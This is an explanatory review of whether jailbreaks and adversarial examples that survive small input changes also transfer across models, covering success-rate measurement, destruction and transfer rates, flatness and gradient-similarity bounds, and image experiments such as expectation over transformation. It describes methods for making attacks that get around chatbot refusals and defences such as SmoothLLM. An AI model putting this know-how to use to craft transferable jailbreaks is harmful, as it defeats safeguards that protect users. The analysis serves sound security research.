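# Does making jailbreaks robust to perturbation also make them transfer across models?

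## What perturbation robustness and transfer mean

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the famous case, an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Researchers then added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) liken such pictures to optical illusions, except that an algorithm finds them, while people craft illusions by hand. The term goes back to about 2014, as Serban, Poll and Visser recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), although researchers had published ways of getting doctored e-mails past spam filters ten years earlier.

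Chatbots have a related weakness. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by its aim, which is to "circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-play. Automated searches produce others, usually in the form of an adversarial suffix, which is a string, often nonsense, that the attacker adds to the end of a request.

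Results about images do not automatically carry over to text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so researchers can cap the change and compare attacks of equal size. Text is made of discrete pieces. A small change to a prompt might be one swapped character or one reworded sentence, and there is no obvious way to measure which is smaller. An image classifier's answer can also be checked against a correct label, whereas a person or program has to judge whether a chatbot's reply actually gave the forbidden help.

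### Source, target and success rate

Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to fool, the target model, but they can build an attack on a model they do have, the source model, and then try it on the target. The attack transfers if it works on both. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines jailbreak transfer in the same way, as when a prompt optimised for one language model elicits harmful behaviour from another, which may have a different architecture and training data. This definition needs a fixed criterion for what counts as a jailbreak, such as the judgement of a safety classifier or a human annotator.

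The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack works. That "or" hides a good deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common version counts requests, and counts a request as broken if any one of up to *K* responses passes the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

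$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one of ninety attempts succeeds is about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the same objection to a comparison of one attack's best result out of 392 with another attack's single response. It likens this to comparing two-year survival under a treatment with three-year survival in the control group.

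How success is judged matters as much as the count. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 100 times each, and the success rate under the language-model judge was 50%. A success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an attack is robust, or even that an attack was used.

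### Five properties that share a name

The word "robust" also has several meanings. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for models that resist adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses it for attack images that stay adversarial after a change of viewpoint or lighting. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use it for attacks that work for many requests on several models. A model trained or wrapped to resist attacks is better called "hardened", so that "robust" describes only attacks. Even then, "robust" can refer to five different properties, which differ in what changes between the first success and the next trial.

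| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation robustness | The input, slightly | The request and the model |
| Reliability | The random draw of the model's answer | The whole input and the model |
| Universality | The request | The jailbreak and the model |
| Survival of a defence | The protection around the model | The attack and the model inside |
| Transfer | The model | The attack |

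A jailbreak can be universal, meaning that it works across many harmful requests, and still almost always fail on another company's model. Zou and colleagues searched for single suffixes that would be universal in this sense. Prompts from that search succeeded up to 84% of the time against the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time against that year's Claude.

Some defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters meant to stop them, one for a model's inputs and one for its outputs. Whether a jailbreak gets past such filters depends on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the defence it must beat. NIST insists on adaptive attacks in testing because the field has a history of publishing defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

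### The destruction rate and the transfer rate

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted to know whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after someone had printed them and photographed the printout. They introduced the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial examples that stop working after a given change. Write $x_k$ for an original image, $x_k^{adv}$ for its adversarial version and $T$ for the change. Let $C$ equal 1 when the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 when it does not. Then

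$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\bigl[1-C(x_k^{adv})\bigr]\,C\bigl(T(x_k^{adv})\bigr)}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\bigl[1-C(x_k^{adv})\bigr]} .$$

The denominator counts images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. The extra factor in the numerator keeps only those that the classifier gets right again after the change. A low destruction rate means high perturbation robustness to that particular change. An adversarial image may still fool the classifier after a change in brightness but not after blurring.

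The transfer rate has the same shape. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call it the fooling rate and define it as

$$t=\frac{Q}{P},$$

where $P$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and $Q$ is the number of those that fool the target model as well.

If 100 images fool the source model and 40 of them no longer do after compression, the destruction rate is 40%. If 55 of the original 100 images, uncompressed, also fool a second model, the transfer rate is 55%.

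Not everyone divides by the number of attacks that worked on the source. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that without this step, the figure also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack did against the source. The difference can be large. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried one attack on two copies of the same classifier that differed only in the randomness of their training. The transfer rate was 13%, while the target's error rate on all the attack images was 32%. But a classifier of this kind gets about 22% of ordinary images wrong, so much of the 32% may not reflect transfer.

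For language models, it is also sensible to compare altered prompts with unaltered prompts sent again, because a chatbot usually draws its answer partly at random, while an image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took text prompts that had already produced a harmful response and resent them unchanged 100 times. On average, the prompts worked about 30% of the time. Altering those prompts and rerunning them once would therefore have given a destruction rate of roughly 70% even if the alteration did nothing.

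Part of the noise may come from the judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when all ten repeated evaluations had to come out harmful. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the automated judge.

### Why one company's defence could concern another

Some defences randomly alter the input before the model answers. A small change should break an attack tuned to the exact input, while the model should still handle an ordinary image or question correctly. Randomised smoothing, which NIST lists among the more promising protections for classifiers, evaluates the model's prediction under noise. SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, uses randomly altered copies of a prompt.

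Such a defence lets through mainly attacks that still work after being altered. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for these attacks. If they also transfer better than ordinary attacks, a company that protects its own model gives attackers a reason to produce inputs that work on other people's models, including models without the defence.

### The hypothesis and its three claims

The conjecture behind this worry comes from work on images. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) experimented with noise-resistant attacks and concluded that adversarial examples robust to random noise tend to transfer better across models. They compared this with the result in learning theory that stable algorithms tend to do better on new data. They left open whether robustness to other transformations would also bring transfer.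 This could already be tested, because *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had reported attacks that withstand a chosen range of transformations, including a physical turtle photographed 100 times.

In one sense, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition. A camera followed by a classifier is itself a system that takes in a scene and outputs a label, and Kurakin and colleagues described their printed images as having transferred to that combination. On this view, perturbation robustness is transfer to a system very similar to the source model, and the remaining question is whether success on similar systems predicts success on very different ones. That question has three parts, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the next.

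The **correlation claim** is that attacks with low destruction rates have high transfer rates. The two papers by Kurakin and colleagues together give it early support. Both used the same three methods of making adversarial images and the same cap on the change to each pixel. On randomly chosen images, photographing the printout destroyed 12.5% of the attacks from the simplest, one-step method, 40.4% from a method that takes many small steps, and 72.2% from a many-step method that aims at the least likely label. Transfer rates between models fell in the same order, from 47–59% to 30–46% to 9–15%. The last method was also the one that fooled its source model more than 99% of the time, so success against the source model is a poor guide to either robustness or transfer. Three methods are weak evidence of a correlation, though, and Wu and colleagues later found that many-step attacks transferred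 better than one-step attacks between most pairs of models.

Rates for whole methods also don't show whether the images that survive compression are the ones that transfer. In the invented case, 60 images survive compression and 55 transfer, but anywhere from 15 to 55 images could do both. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect about 33 to do both. Suppose instead that 45 of the 60 survivors transfer, and only 10 of the 40 images that compression destroyed. Survivors are then more likely to transfer, but the destruction and transfer rates are the same as before.

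The stronger, **causal claim** is that making an attack more robust makes it transfer more. Robustness and transfer could be correlated without this, because a third factor may drive both. The size of the alteration is an obvious candidate. With the one-step method, photographing destroyed 61.1% of attacks at the smallest size Kurakin and colleagues printed and 12.5% at the largest, and their other paper shows that transfer also rises with size. For language models, the strength of the jailbreak could be such a factor, since *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that strength and the similarity of the two models predict transfer. A fair test has to raise robustness while holding such factors fixed.

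The **deployment claim** is that defences trigger this in practice. It depends on the causal claim, or something close to it, and on facts about attackers. Suppose the compression in the invented case is company A's defence, and the second model belongs to company B. Of the original 100 attacks, 60 get past A's defence, and 45 of those 60 (75%) also work on B's model, compared with 55% of the original 100. The attacks that beat the defence do transfer better, but B is no worse off, because A's defence only filters existing attacks and the same 55 still work on B's model. B's risk rises if attackers respond to A's defence by building robust attacks they would not otherwise have built and then using them on B, and it falls if enough attackers give up.

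## What theory predicts about robust attacks and transfer

Suppose an input is a single number, and the source model makes a mistake on any number between 2 and 6, so every number in that range is a working attack. An attack at 4 still works after a change of up to 2 in either direction, while an attack at 2.1 stops working if the number drops by more than 0.1. The attack at 4 is therefore much more robust to perturbation.

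Suppose also that the target model fails on the same range shifted by $s$, from $2+s$ to $6+s$. An attack at $x$ transfers if $s$ lies between $x-6$ and $x-2$. The attack at 4 transfers for any shift from −2 to 2, and the attack at 2.1 for any shift from −3.9 to 0.1. How often each one transfers depends on how often each shift occurs.

| Range in which every shift is equally likely | Attack at 4 transfers | Attack at 2.1 transfers |
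|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 100% | 52.5% |
| −3 to 3 | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| −4 to 4 | 50% | 50% |
| −4 to −2 | 0% | 95% |

The robust attack has a large advantage when the models are similar, but the advantage shrinks as they become less similar and disappears when all shifts of up to 4 are equally likely. In the last row, where all the target models differ from the source in the same direction, robustness reduces transfer because the middle of the source's range lies outside the target's.

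Shifting the target's failing range by $s$ has the same effect as shifting the input by $-s$. In this example, an attack that survives small changes to the input must therefore also survive small shifts of the range, but only because the two models are otherwise identical. A real target may have a smaller failing range than the source, or none near the attack.

### The analogy with generalisation

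Wu and colleagues compared robust attacks with stable learning algorithms. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) say in *Transferability Bound Theory* that most methods for making attacks transfer come from a similar analogy. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its loss (a measure of error) is low on the training examples. They hope the loss will also be low on new examples, in which case the model generalises.

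Attackers do something similar, but they adjust an input instead of the model. They change the input until their own loss, which is low when the attack works, is low on the source model, and hope that it will also be low on the target. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare optimising the alteration to training, and trying it on unknown models to testing.

Fan and colleagues describe an intuition for why flatness should help a model handle new data. The loss on new data looks roughly like the loss on the training data, slightly shifted. If training ended in a narrow valley, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss steeply, this shift raises the loss much more than it would in a wide valley. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, has impressive results in practice. For attacks,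 the argument is that the target model's loss is a shifted copy of the source model's, so an attack in a flat region of the source's loss should still work on the target.

Experimenters adopted this idea before anyone had proved much about it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports that flat attacks transfer better, but acknowledges that the link still lacked a theoretical analysis. Two years later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote that concrete evidence connecting the two fields was still lacking. To provide some, they plotted results on seven target models and found that attacks succeeded more often where the attacker's loss was lower. The loss is already close to a measure of attack success, and this finding is not evidence either way on whether flatness helps.

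The analogy also assumes that source and target models come independently from the same distribution, as standard generalisation theorems require of training and test examples. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, point out that the models generally don't. Their example is an attack built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried on a vision transformer. The two models may have learned from the same pictures, but they differ greatly in architecture and training, so a standard generalisation bound could mislead. Sample sizes differ too, since a classifier may learn from a million images while an attacker often has only one source model, which is a poor basis for generalising.

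Researchers dispute whether flatness explains even ordinary generalisation. Fan and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues, which showed that networks with sharp minima can do well on new data, and a 2023 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation, particularly in large networks.

### A bound with a term for sharpness

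Zheng and colleagues try to repair the analogy with a bound that allows the source and target models to come from different distributions. The bound is a ceiling on how badly an attack does against the targets. Write $\hat x$ for the attack and $R_T(\hat x)$ for its expected failure on target models from a distribution $P_T$. The attacker has $K$ source models, drawn from a distribution $P_S$, and $\hat R_S$ is the average failure on those $K$ models. Then, with high probability,

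$$R_T(\hat x)\le \hat R_S(\hat x)+\Bigl[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(\hat x+\epsilon)-\hat R_S(\hat x)\Bigr]+\frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\|P_S)+c_2r+\varepsilon_K .$$

| Term | What it measures | Does a more robust attack lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat R_S(\hat x)$ | Average failure on the source models | No, and it may rise |
| The bracket | Sharpness: the extra failure at the worst point within distance $\rho$ of the attack | Yes |
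| $D/c_1$ | Discrepancy: how far source and target models can disagree about attacks that work on the sources | No |
| $c_2r$ | A constant, where $r$ is the most an attack may fail on the sources and still count as working | No |
| $\varepsilon_K$ | A confidence term, for having only $K$ source models | Only indirectly, by allowing a larger $\rho$ |

In the simplest version of the theorem, the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and the constant drops out. The discrepancy is then the largest gap between an attack's average failure on target models and on source models, among all attacks that work on the source models.

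The average failure plus the sharpness equals the failure at the worst point near the attack, so the bound is relevant to perturbation robustness, at least when robustness means surviving every change up to a certain size. The bound is less relevant to a particular change such as blurring, which can alter many pixels at once. An attack may survive blurring even though some much smaller change would break it.

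The proof has two steps. The first goes from the attacker's $K$ models to all models of the same kind, and this is where sharpness appears. The theorem therefore supports the idea that a flat attack carries over to more models like the attacker's own. The second step goes from those models to the targets and adds the discrepancy and the constant. This is the step that matters for transfer to another company's model, and flatness contributes nothing to it. Zheng and colleagues write that sharpness alone is "insufficient to guarantee high transferability".

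An example with invented numbers shows how the discrepancy term can determine whether reducing sharpness gives the attacker a useful guarantee. The loss is 1 when an attack fails and 0 when it works. Average failure on the sources is 0.05, the confidence term is also 0.05, and the attacker cuts the sharpness from 0.30 to 0.05. If the discrepancy term is 0.10, the ceiling on failure falls from 50% to 25%. If it is 0.90, the ceiling falls from 130% to 105%. Failure can never exceed 100%, so in the second case the attacker has no guarantee before or after the cut.

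Even a useful upper bound on transfer failure only limits how high failure can be, so the bound can fall while actual failure stays the same. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless write that their bound implies a positive correlation between transfer and the factors in it.

The ceiling can also be very loose, as the one-dimensional example shows. If the shift lies between −2 and 2, an attack at the edge of the source's range fails half the time, so the discrepancy is 0.5. If the shift lies between −4 and 4, every attack in the range fails half the time, so the discrepancy is again 0.5. Apart from the confidence term, the ceiling for the attack at 4 is the same in both cases, although that attack always transfers in the first case and transfers half the time in the second. The discrepancy is a worst case over all working attacks, so it can be high even when models agree about the robust ones.

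Zhang, Wang and colleagues give a similar bound that measures the discrepancy between the two models only in the neighbourhood of the attack. This is an improvement, but the discrepancy now changes with the attack. The two models may disagree more at a flatter spot, so moving there need not lower the total. The bound therefore doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that its flatness term "clearly" leads to better transfer.

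The same paper distinguishes two kinds of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness depends on the largest rise in the attacker's loss within a given distance of the attack, and first-order flatness depends on the steepest slope within that distance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues worry about small flat patches surrounded by steep ground, which they call deceptive flatness. The attack at 2.1 is an example. It is perfectly flat within a distance of 0.05 but still fails against about half of the shifted targets, so calling an attack flat means little without giving the distance.

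### How many source models a guarantee needs

The confidence term in Zheng and colleagues' bound has roughly the form

$$\varepsilon_K\approx\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\ln\!\Bigl(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2}\bigl(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln K}{d}}\bigr)^2\Bigr)+\ln\frac K\delta}{2(K-1)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\gamma$ is the cap on the change to each value, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With one source model the denominator is zero, so there is no guarantee at all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If $\rho$ equals $\gamma$, the confidence term alone exceeds 1 unless the attacker has more than 500 source models. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker would need more than 26,000. The formula may still identify the right factors, but it doesn't guarantee anything about attacks on a handful of models.

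Attacks on several source models at once have a theory of their own, in which flatness plays no role. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, assume that source and target models come from the same distribution. They define the transferability error as the gap between the average loss that an attack causes across this distribution and the most that any attack of the same size could cause. Here a high loss means that the model is wrong. If the loss is the squared difference between a model's prediction $f$ and the correct answer $y$, the average splits exactly into two parts:

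$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f-y)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb E[f]-y\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Yao and colleagues infer that attacks transfer better when the source models are both easy to fool and diverse. But when transfer is measured by average loss, an attack that fools fewer models can score higher. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and any negative prediction is a mistake. An attack that makes every model predict −0.2 fools all of them, and its average squared loss is 1.44. If a second attack makes half the models predict −1 while the other half predict 1, it fools only half of them, but its average loss is 2.

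### Smooth models and similar gradients

Two other papers bound transfer from properties of the models and leave the attack's flatness out. Both use gradients. The gradient of a model's loss at an input is the direction of change that makes the model wrong fastest. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two models, $F$ and $G$:

$$S=\frac{\nabla\ell_F\cdot\nabla\ell_G}{\|\nabla\ell_F\|\,\|\nabla\ell_G\|}.$$

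It is 1 when the same direction does the most damage to both models, and 0 when the two directions are perpendicular.

Smoothness describes how slowly a model's gradient changes as the input moves. In *TRS* (2021), a model is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a local version, the largest curvature of the loss at ordinary data points. In both cases a smaller number means a smoother model. A smooth model is not necessarily flat, since a linear model has $\beta=0$, the smoothest possible, but its loss can be steep everywhere.

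*TRS* is about defence. Its aim is to stop attacks from spreading between the models of an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together. For an attack that tries to produce one particular wrong label, it proves the upper bound

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\Bigl(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\Bigr)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, $B$ is a limit on how steep the losses can be, and $\bar S$ is the highest gradient similarity at any input. The term $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label before the attack, so it measures how far the attacker has to lower the loss. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

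The square root reflects the angle between the two gradients. If they are perpendicular, every direction is at least 45 degrees away from one of them, so no attack can change both losses at the maximum rate. This holds at the original image, but if the gradients turn quickly, they may point the same way a short distance from it. The term $\beta\epsilon^2$ allows for that. For example, if the gradients are perpendicular, both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\epsilon=1$ and $B=2$, the upper bound on transfer is 18% when $\beta=0.5$ and 34% when $\beta=1$. When $\beta=1.5$, the bound is above 100%, so it no longer limits transfer even though the gradients are perpendicular.

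Zhang, Hu and colleagues look at the problem from the attacker's side and prove a lower bound. In simplified form it is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S},$$

where $\underline S$ is the lowest gradient similarity on the data, and $C$ and $k$ are positive. The bound is higher when the attack is more likely to fool the source model, and lower when either model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. It is also higher when the source model is smoother.

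Suppose an attack has raised the source model's loss by 3. Some of that rise came from moving along the original gradient, and some may have come from the gradient changing direction along the way. If the change in direction can account for at most 1, then moving along the original gradient accounts for at least 2. If the model is smoother and the change in direction can account for at most 0.2, then moving along the original gradient accounts for at least 2.8. Moving along the source's gradient also raises the loss of a target model whose gradient points the same way, but the rise caused by changes in the source's gradient may not transfer.

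So smoothness has no fixed effect on transfer. It makes the gradients at the original input a better guide to what an attack will do. *TRS* gives both an upper and a lower bound on transfer, and these move closer together as $\beta$ falls, so gradient similarity matters more. Smoothness lowers the upper bound when two models have different gradients and raises the lower bound when they have similar ones. The two papers also differ in how much control they assume over the models. A defender can smooth every model in an ensemble and push their gradients apart, while an attacker can usually choose only the source model.

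In this work, greater gradient similarity raises both the upper and the lower bound on transfer. Yao and colleagues summarise the result backwards, as suggesting that less similarity improves transfer.

Neither bound depends on the attack's robustness, but the smoothness of the source model could explain why robust attacks tend to transfer. At a peak of a $\beta$-smooth model's loss, a step of length $\rho$ lowers the loss by at most $\beta\rho^2/2$. Attacks that reach a peak on a smooth source model are therefore flat, and they may transfer well because the source is smooth. Making an attack flatter without changing the source model might then improve transfer much less. An attacker also can't simply make the source as smooth as possible, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that training it on adversarial examples makes it smoother but also makes its gradients less similar to those of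 other models.

### The objection to flatness

Fan and colleagues dispute directly that flatness ensures transfer. They write the loss on the target as the loss on the source plus a difference $D$, which captures what changes when the attack moves from one model to the other. For a small alteration $\delta$ to an image $x$, they derive the bound

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E\bigl[D(x+\delta)^2\bigr]\le{}&\mathbb E\bigl[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\bigr]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb E\bigl[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\log F(x+\delta)\|^2\bigr]\\&+2\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\bigl|\partial_i^2\log F(x+\delta)\bigr|\Bigr].\end{aligned}$$

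The top line measures how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on the original images. The middle line measures the slope of the source model $F$ at the attack, and the bottom line measures its curvature there. $C$ is a constant no greater than 1. Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small slope, so an attack can be flat by their definition and still have a poor bound if the curvature is large.

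They illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at $x=0$ and $x\approx1.25$, where the size of its curvature is 2 and 6.28 respectively. At $x\approx0.81$ the curvature is zero and the slope is 1.28, so this point is better than either flat one for minimising the sum of slope and curvature.

Fan and colleagues have shown that a zero slope at a single point is not enough for transfer, but they haven't shown that robust attacks don't transfer. Perturbation robustness depends on the whole neighbourhood around an attack. Where curvature is high, the loss changes quickly a short distance away, so the neighbourhood isn't flat. The sharpness term in Zheng and colleagues' bound would reflect this. Fan and colleagues' own attack method also looks for a flat neighbourhood, by penalising steep slopes at points around the attack.

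The difference between the models is the more serious obstacle, but Fan and colleagues expect it to be small. They reason that both models should do well on ordinary images, and that models with similar losses should have similar gradients. They infer that a source model only needs to make predictions close to the target's, even if its architecture and training data are different. But two classifiers can both label ordinary images well and still have very different gradients, and *TRS* deliberately trains ensembles of such classifiers.

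### When the input is text

All these bounds on image attacks treat an input as a list of numbers that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Fan and colleagues' theorem holds only for small changes to inputs with a continuous probability density. *TRS* relies on Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list.

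A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and its loss has a gradient with respect to those vectors. But most nearby vectors match no token, so no typed prompt can produce them. Replacing a token means jumping to a different vector, and the gradient at the original vector may poorly predict the loss after the jump. The image bounds also stop applying when jumps are large. In the numerical example for *TRS*, doubling $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 makes the bound's denominator negative even for the smoothest model.

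Gradient similarity is also harder to apply to language models. Measuring the angle between two models' gradients requires the gradients to have the same number of components. Two image classifiers can meet this requirement by taking the same pixels as input, but two language models may split a sentence into different tokens and represent those tokens with vectors of different lengths. *TRS* can connect loss to an attack's success because a classifier picks the label with the lowest loss. No such rule decides whether a chatbot's reply counts as a jailbreak, so loss is a less direct guide to success there.

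Part of the flatness argument does survive. A neighbourhood can be the set of all prompts within a certain number of changed characters, or a set of paraphrases, and the average failure within it is still well defined. Zheng and colleagues start from a general result called the PAC-Bayes theorem, which doesn't need continuity. Consider a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Suppose that an attacker finds $M$ variants that work on $K$ source models and picks one at random. If we treat all possible suffixes as equally likely beforehand, the variants' average failure on new models from the same distribution is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

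$$\sqrt{\frac{20\ln 32{,}000-\ln M+\ln(K/\delta)}{2(K-1)}}.$$

The bound falls as the number of working variants rises, so this is a version of the flatness argument for text. But the effect is small, since a million working variants subtract only about 14 from the term $20\ln 32{,}000$, which is about 207. The attacker would need roughly a hundred source models to bring the bound below 100%, and the target would have to come from the same distribution as those models.

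Whether robustness predicts transfer also depends on which changes the attack survives. In the one-dimensional example, robustness predicts transfer because switching models has the same effect as shifting the input. Something similar could hold for text if switching models resembles some change to the prompt. If two language models differ mainly in how they split words into tokens, an attack that survives swapped characters might be more likely to transfer, because swapping characters also changes the split. But surviving swapped characters may be unrelated to transfer if the models differ mainly in which kinds of request their developers trained them to refuse.

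## Image experiments that make the attack itself more robust

The most direct way to test whether robustness causes transfer is to keep the source and target models fixed and change only how the attacker builds the attack. Researchers have done this with images since about 2017, and making the attack more robust usually increases transfer, often by a lot. It is harder to show that robustness is the reason, because the techniques that make an attack robust also change how the attacker searches for one.

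### Attacks that survive the physical world

The first robust attacks were not meant to fool other models. An ordinary attacker optimises an altered image exactly as it stands, and the image often stops working once somebody prints it and photographs it from another angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* proposed optimising the attack's average effect over many random changes instead, and called this expectation over transformation. Let $x'$ be the altered image, $y^*$ the wrong label the attacker wants, and $t$ a random change from a range $\mathcal T$ that the attacker chooses in advance. The attacker then tries to maximise

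$$\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\bigl[\log P\bigl(y^*\mid t(x')\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The attacker must also keep the visible alteration small, on average, after the same changes.

For example, suppose one image gets the wrong label with probability 0.99 when upright and 0.01 when tilted, and another gets it with probability 0.7 in both positions. An ordinary attacker prefers the first image. If upright and tilted views are equally likely, the average log probability is about −2.3 for the first image and −0.36 for the second, so expectation over transformation favours the second.

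The paper tested 1,000 images under random rotation, resizing, shifting, noise and changes of brightness. On average, an image received the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of its randomly altered versions. The attack succeeded less often on solid objects. The classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

All these tests used one classifier, so they don't measure transfer between models. The paper also gives no guarantee for changes outside the chosen range. According to the paper, a wider range generally requires a larger alteration, and a larger alteration would itself improve transfer.

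*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested robust attacks on other models. Each attack was a single alteration that works on many images and survives random changes. When moved from one convolutional network to another, among four tested, the alterations had a success rate of at least 65% under those changes. When the source or target was a vision transformer, the lowest rate was 32%. So robustness can carry over to another model, but these figures don't compare robust attacks with ordinary ones.

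### Averaging over noise

Wu and colleagues made that comparison in 2018. They started from the observation that a classifier's gradient can change erratically between almost identical images, even when the classifier is accurate. They suspected that these fluctuations were peculiar to each model, so an attacker who followed them would find weaknesses that other models lacked. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image should cancel much of the fluctuation. In effect, the attacker maximises

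$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\bigl[J(x'+\xi)\bigr],$$

where $J$ is the source model's own loss, which is high when the model is wrong, and $\xi$ is random Gaussian noise. This is expectation over transformation with noise as the only change.

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and kept only those that every model classified correctly. The models were convolutional networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. The ordinary and averaged attacks had the same cap on the change to each pixel and used the same number of gradient calculations, so averaging did not give the attacker extra computation.

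Averaging improved transfer for all twenty pairs of source and target models, and the mean success rate on the targets rose from 47% to 72%. Against ResNet-152, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 80.6% for attacks built on DenseNet-121 and from 14.3% to 33.5% for attacks built on VGG-13. Averaging also helped when Wu and colleagues built attacks on several source models at once.

They then tested whether the attacks had become more robust, using DenseNet-121 as the source model and ResNet-34 as the target. Averaged attacks had much lower destruction rates under rotation, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression. The attacker had optimised only for noise, so some robustness carried over to the other three changes.

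This is good evidence that one intervention raises both robustness and transfer, but weaker evidence that robustness causes transfer. Wu and colleagues also found that averaging made the source model's gradient more similar to the target's, and that averaging over more copies increased the similarity. In theory, greater gradient similarity can raise transfer by itself. For one image, they split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step along either one fooled ResNet-34, but only the averaged direction easily fooled DenseNet-121. Averaging may therefore work mainly by finding a direction the two models share, with robustness to noise as a by-product.

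Transfer peaked at an intermediate noise level, which differed between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161. Too little noise leaves the fluctuations in place, while too much makes the attacker optimise for images too different from the one they will use. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* found a similar peak when it varied the size of the neighbourhood around the attack. These experiments measured transfer but not robustness, so it is unclear whether attacks past the peak were still robust but transferred badly, or had also stopped being robust.

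The 2018 experiments compared averaging with a basic attack that few researchers would now consider strong, but their central result has held up. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on eight other models, including two vision transformers and three models hardened by training on adversarial examples. A standard attack with momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, fooled those models 28.6% of the time on average. Averaging over random noise around the image raised this to 63.7%. But the averaged attack also used many more gradient calculations here, so Wu and colleagues' comparison is fairer.

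### Where averaging failed

Averaging made almost no difference when Wu and colleagues used LeNet as the source. LeNet is a small network of a much older design, and they trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Attacks built on LeNet fooled ResNet-20 in 30.8% of cases without averaging and 31.7% with it. With a one-step attack, averaging lowered the success rate slightly, from 29.0% to 28.7%.

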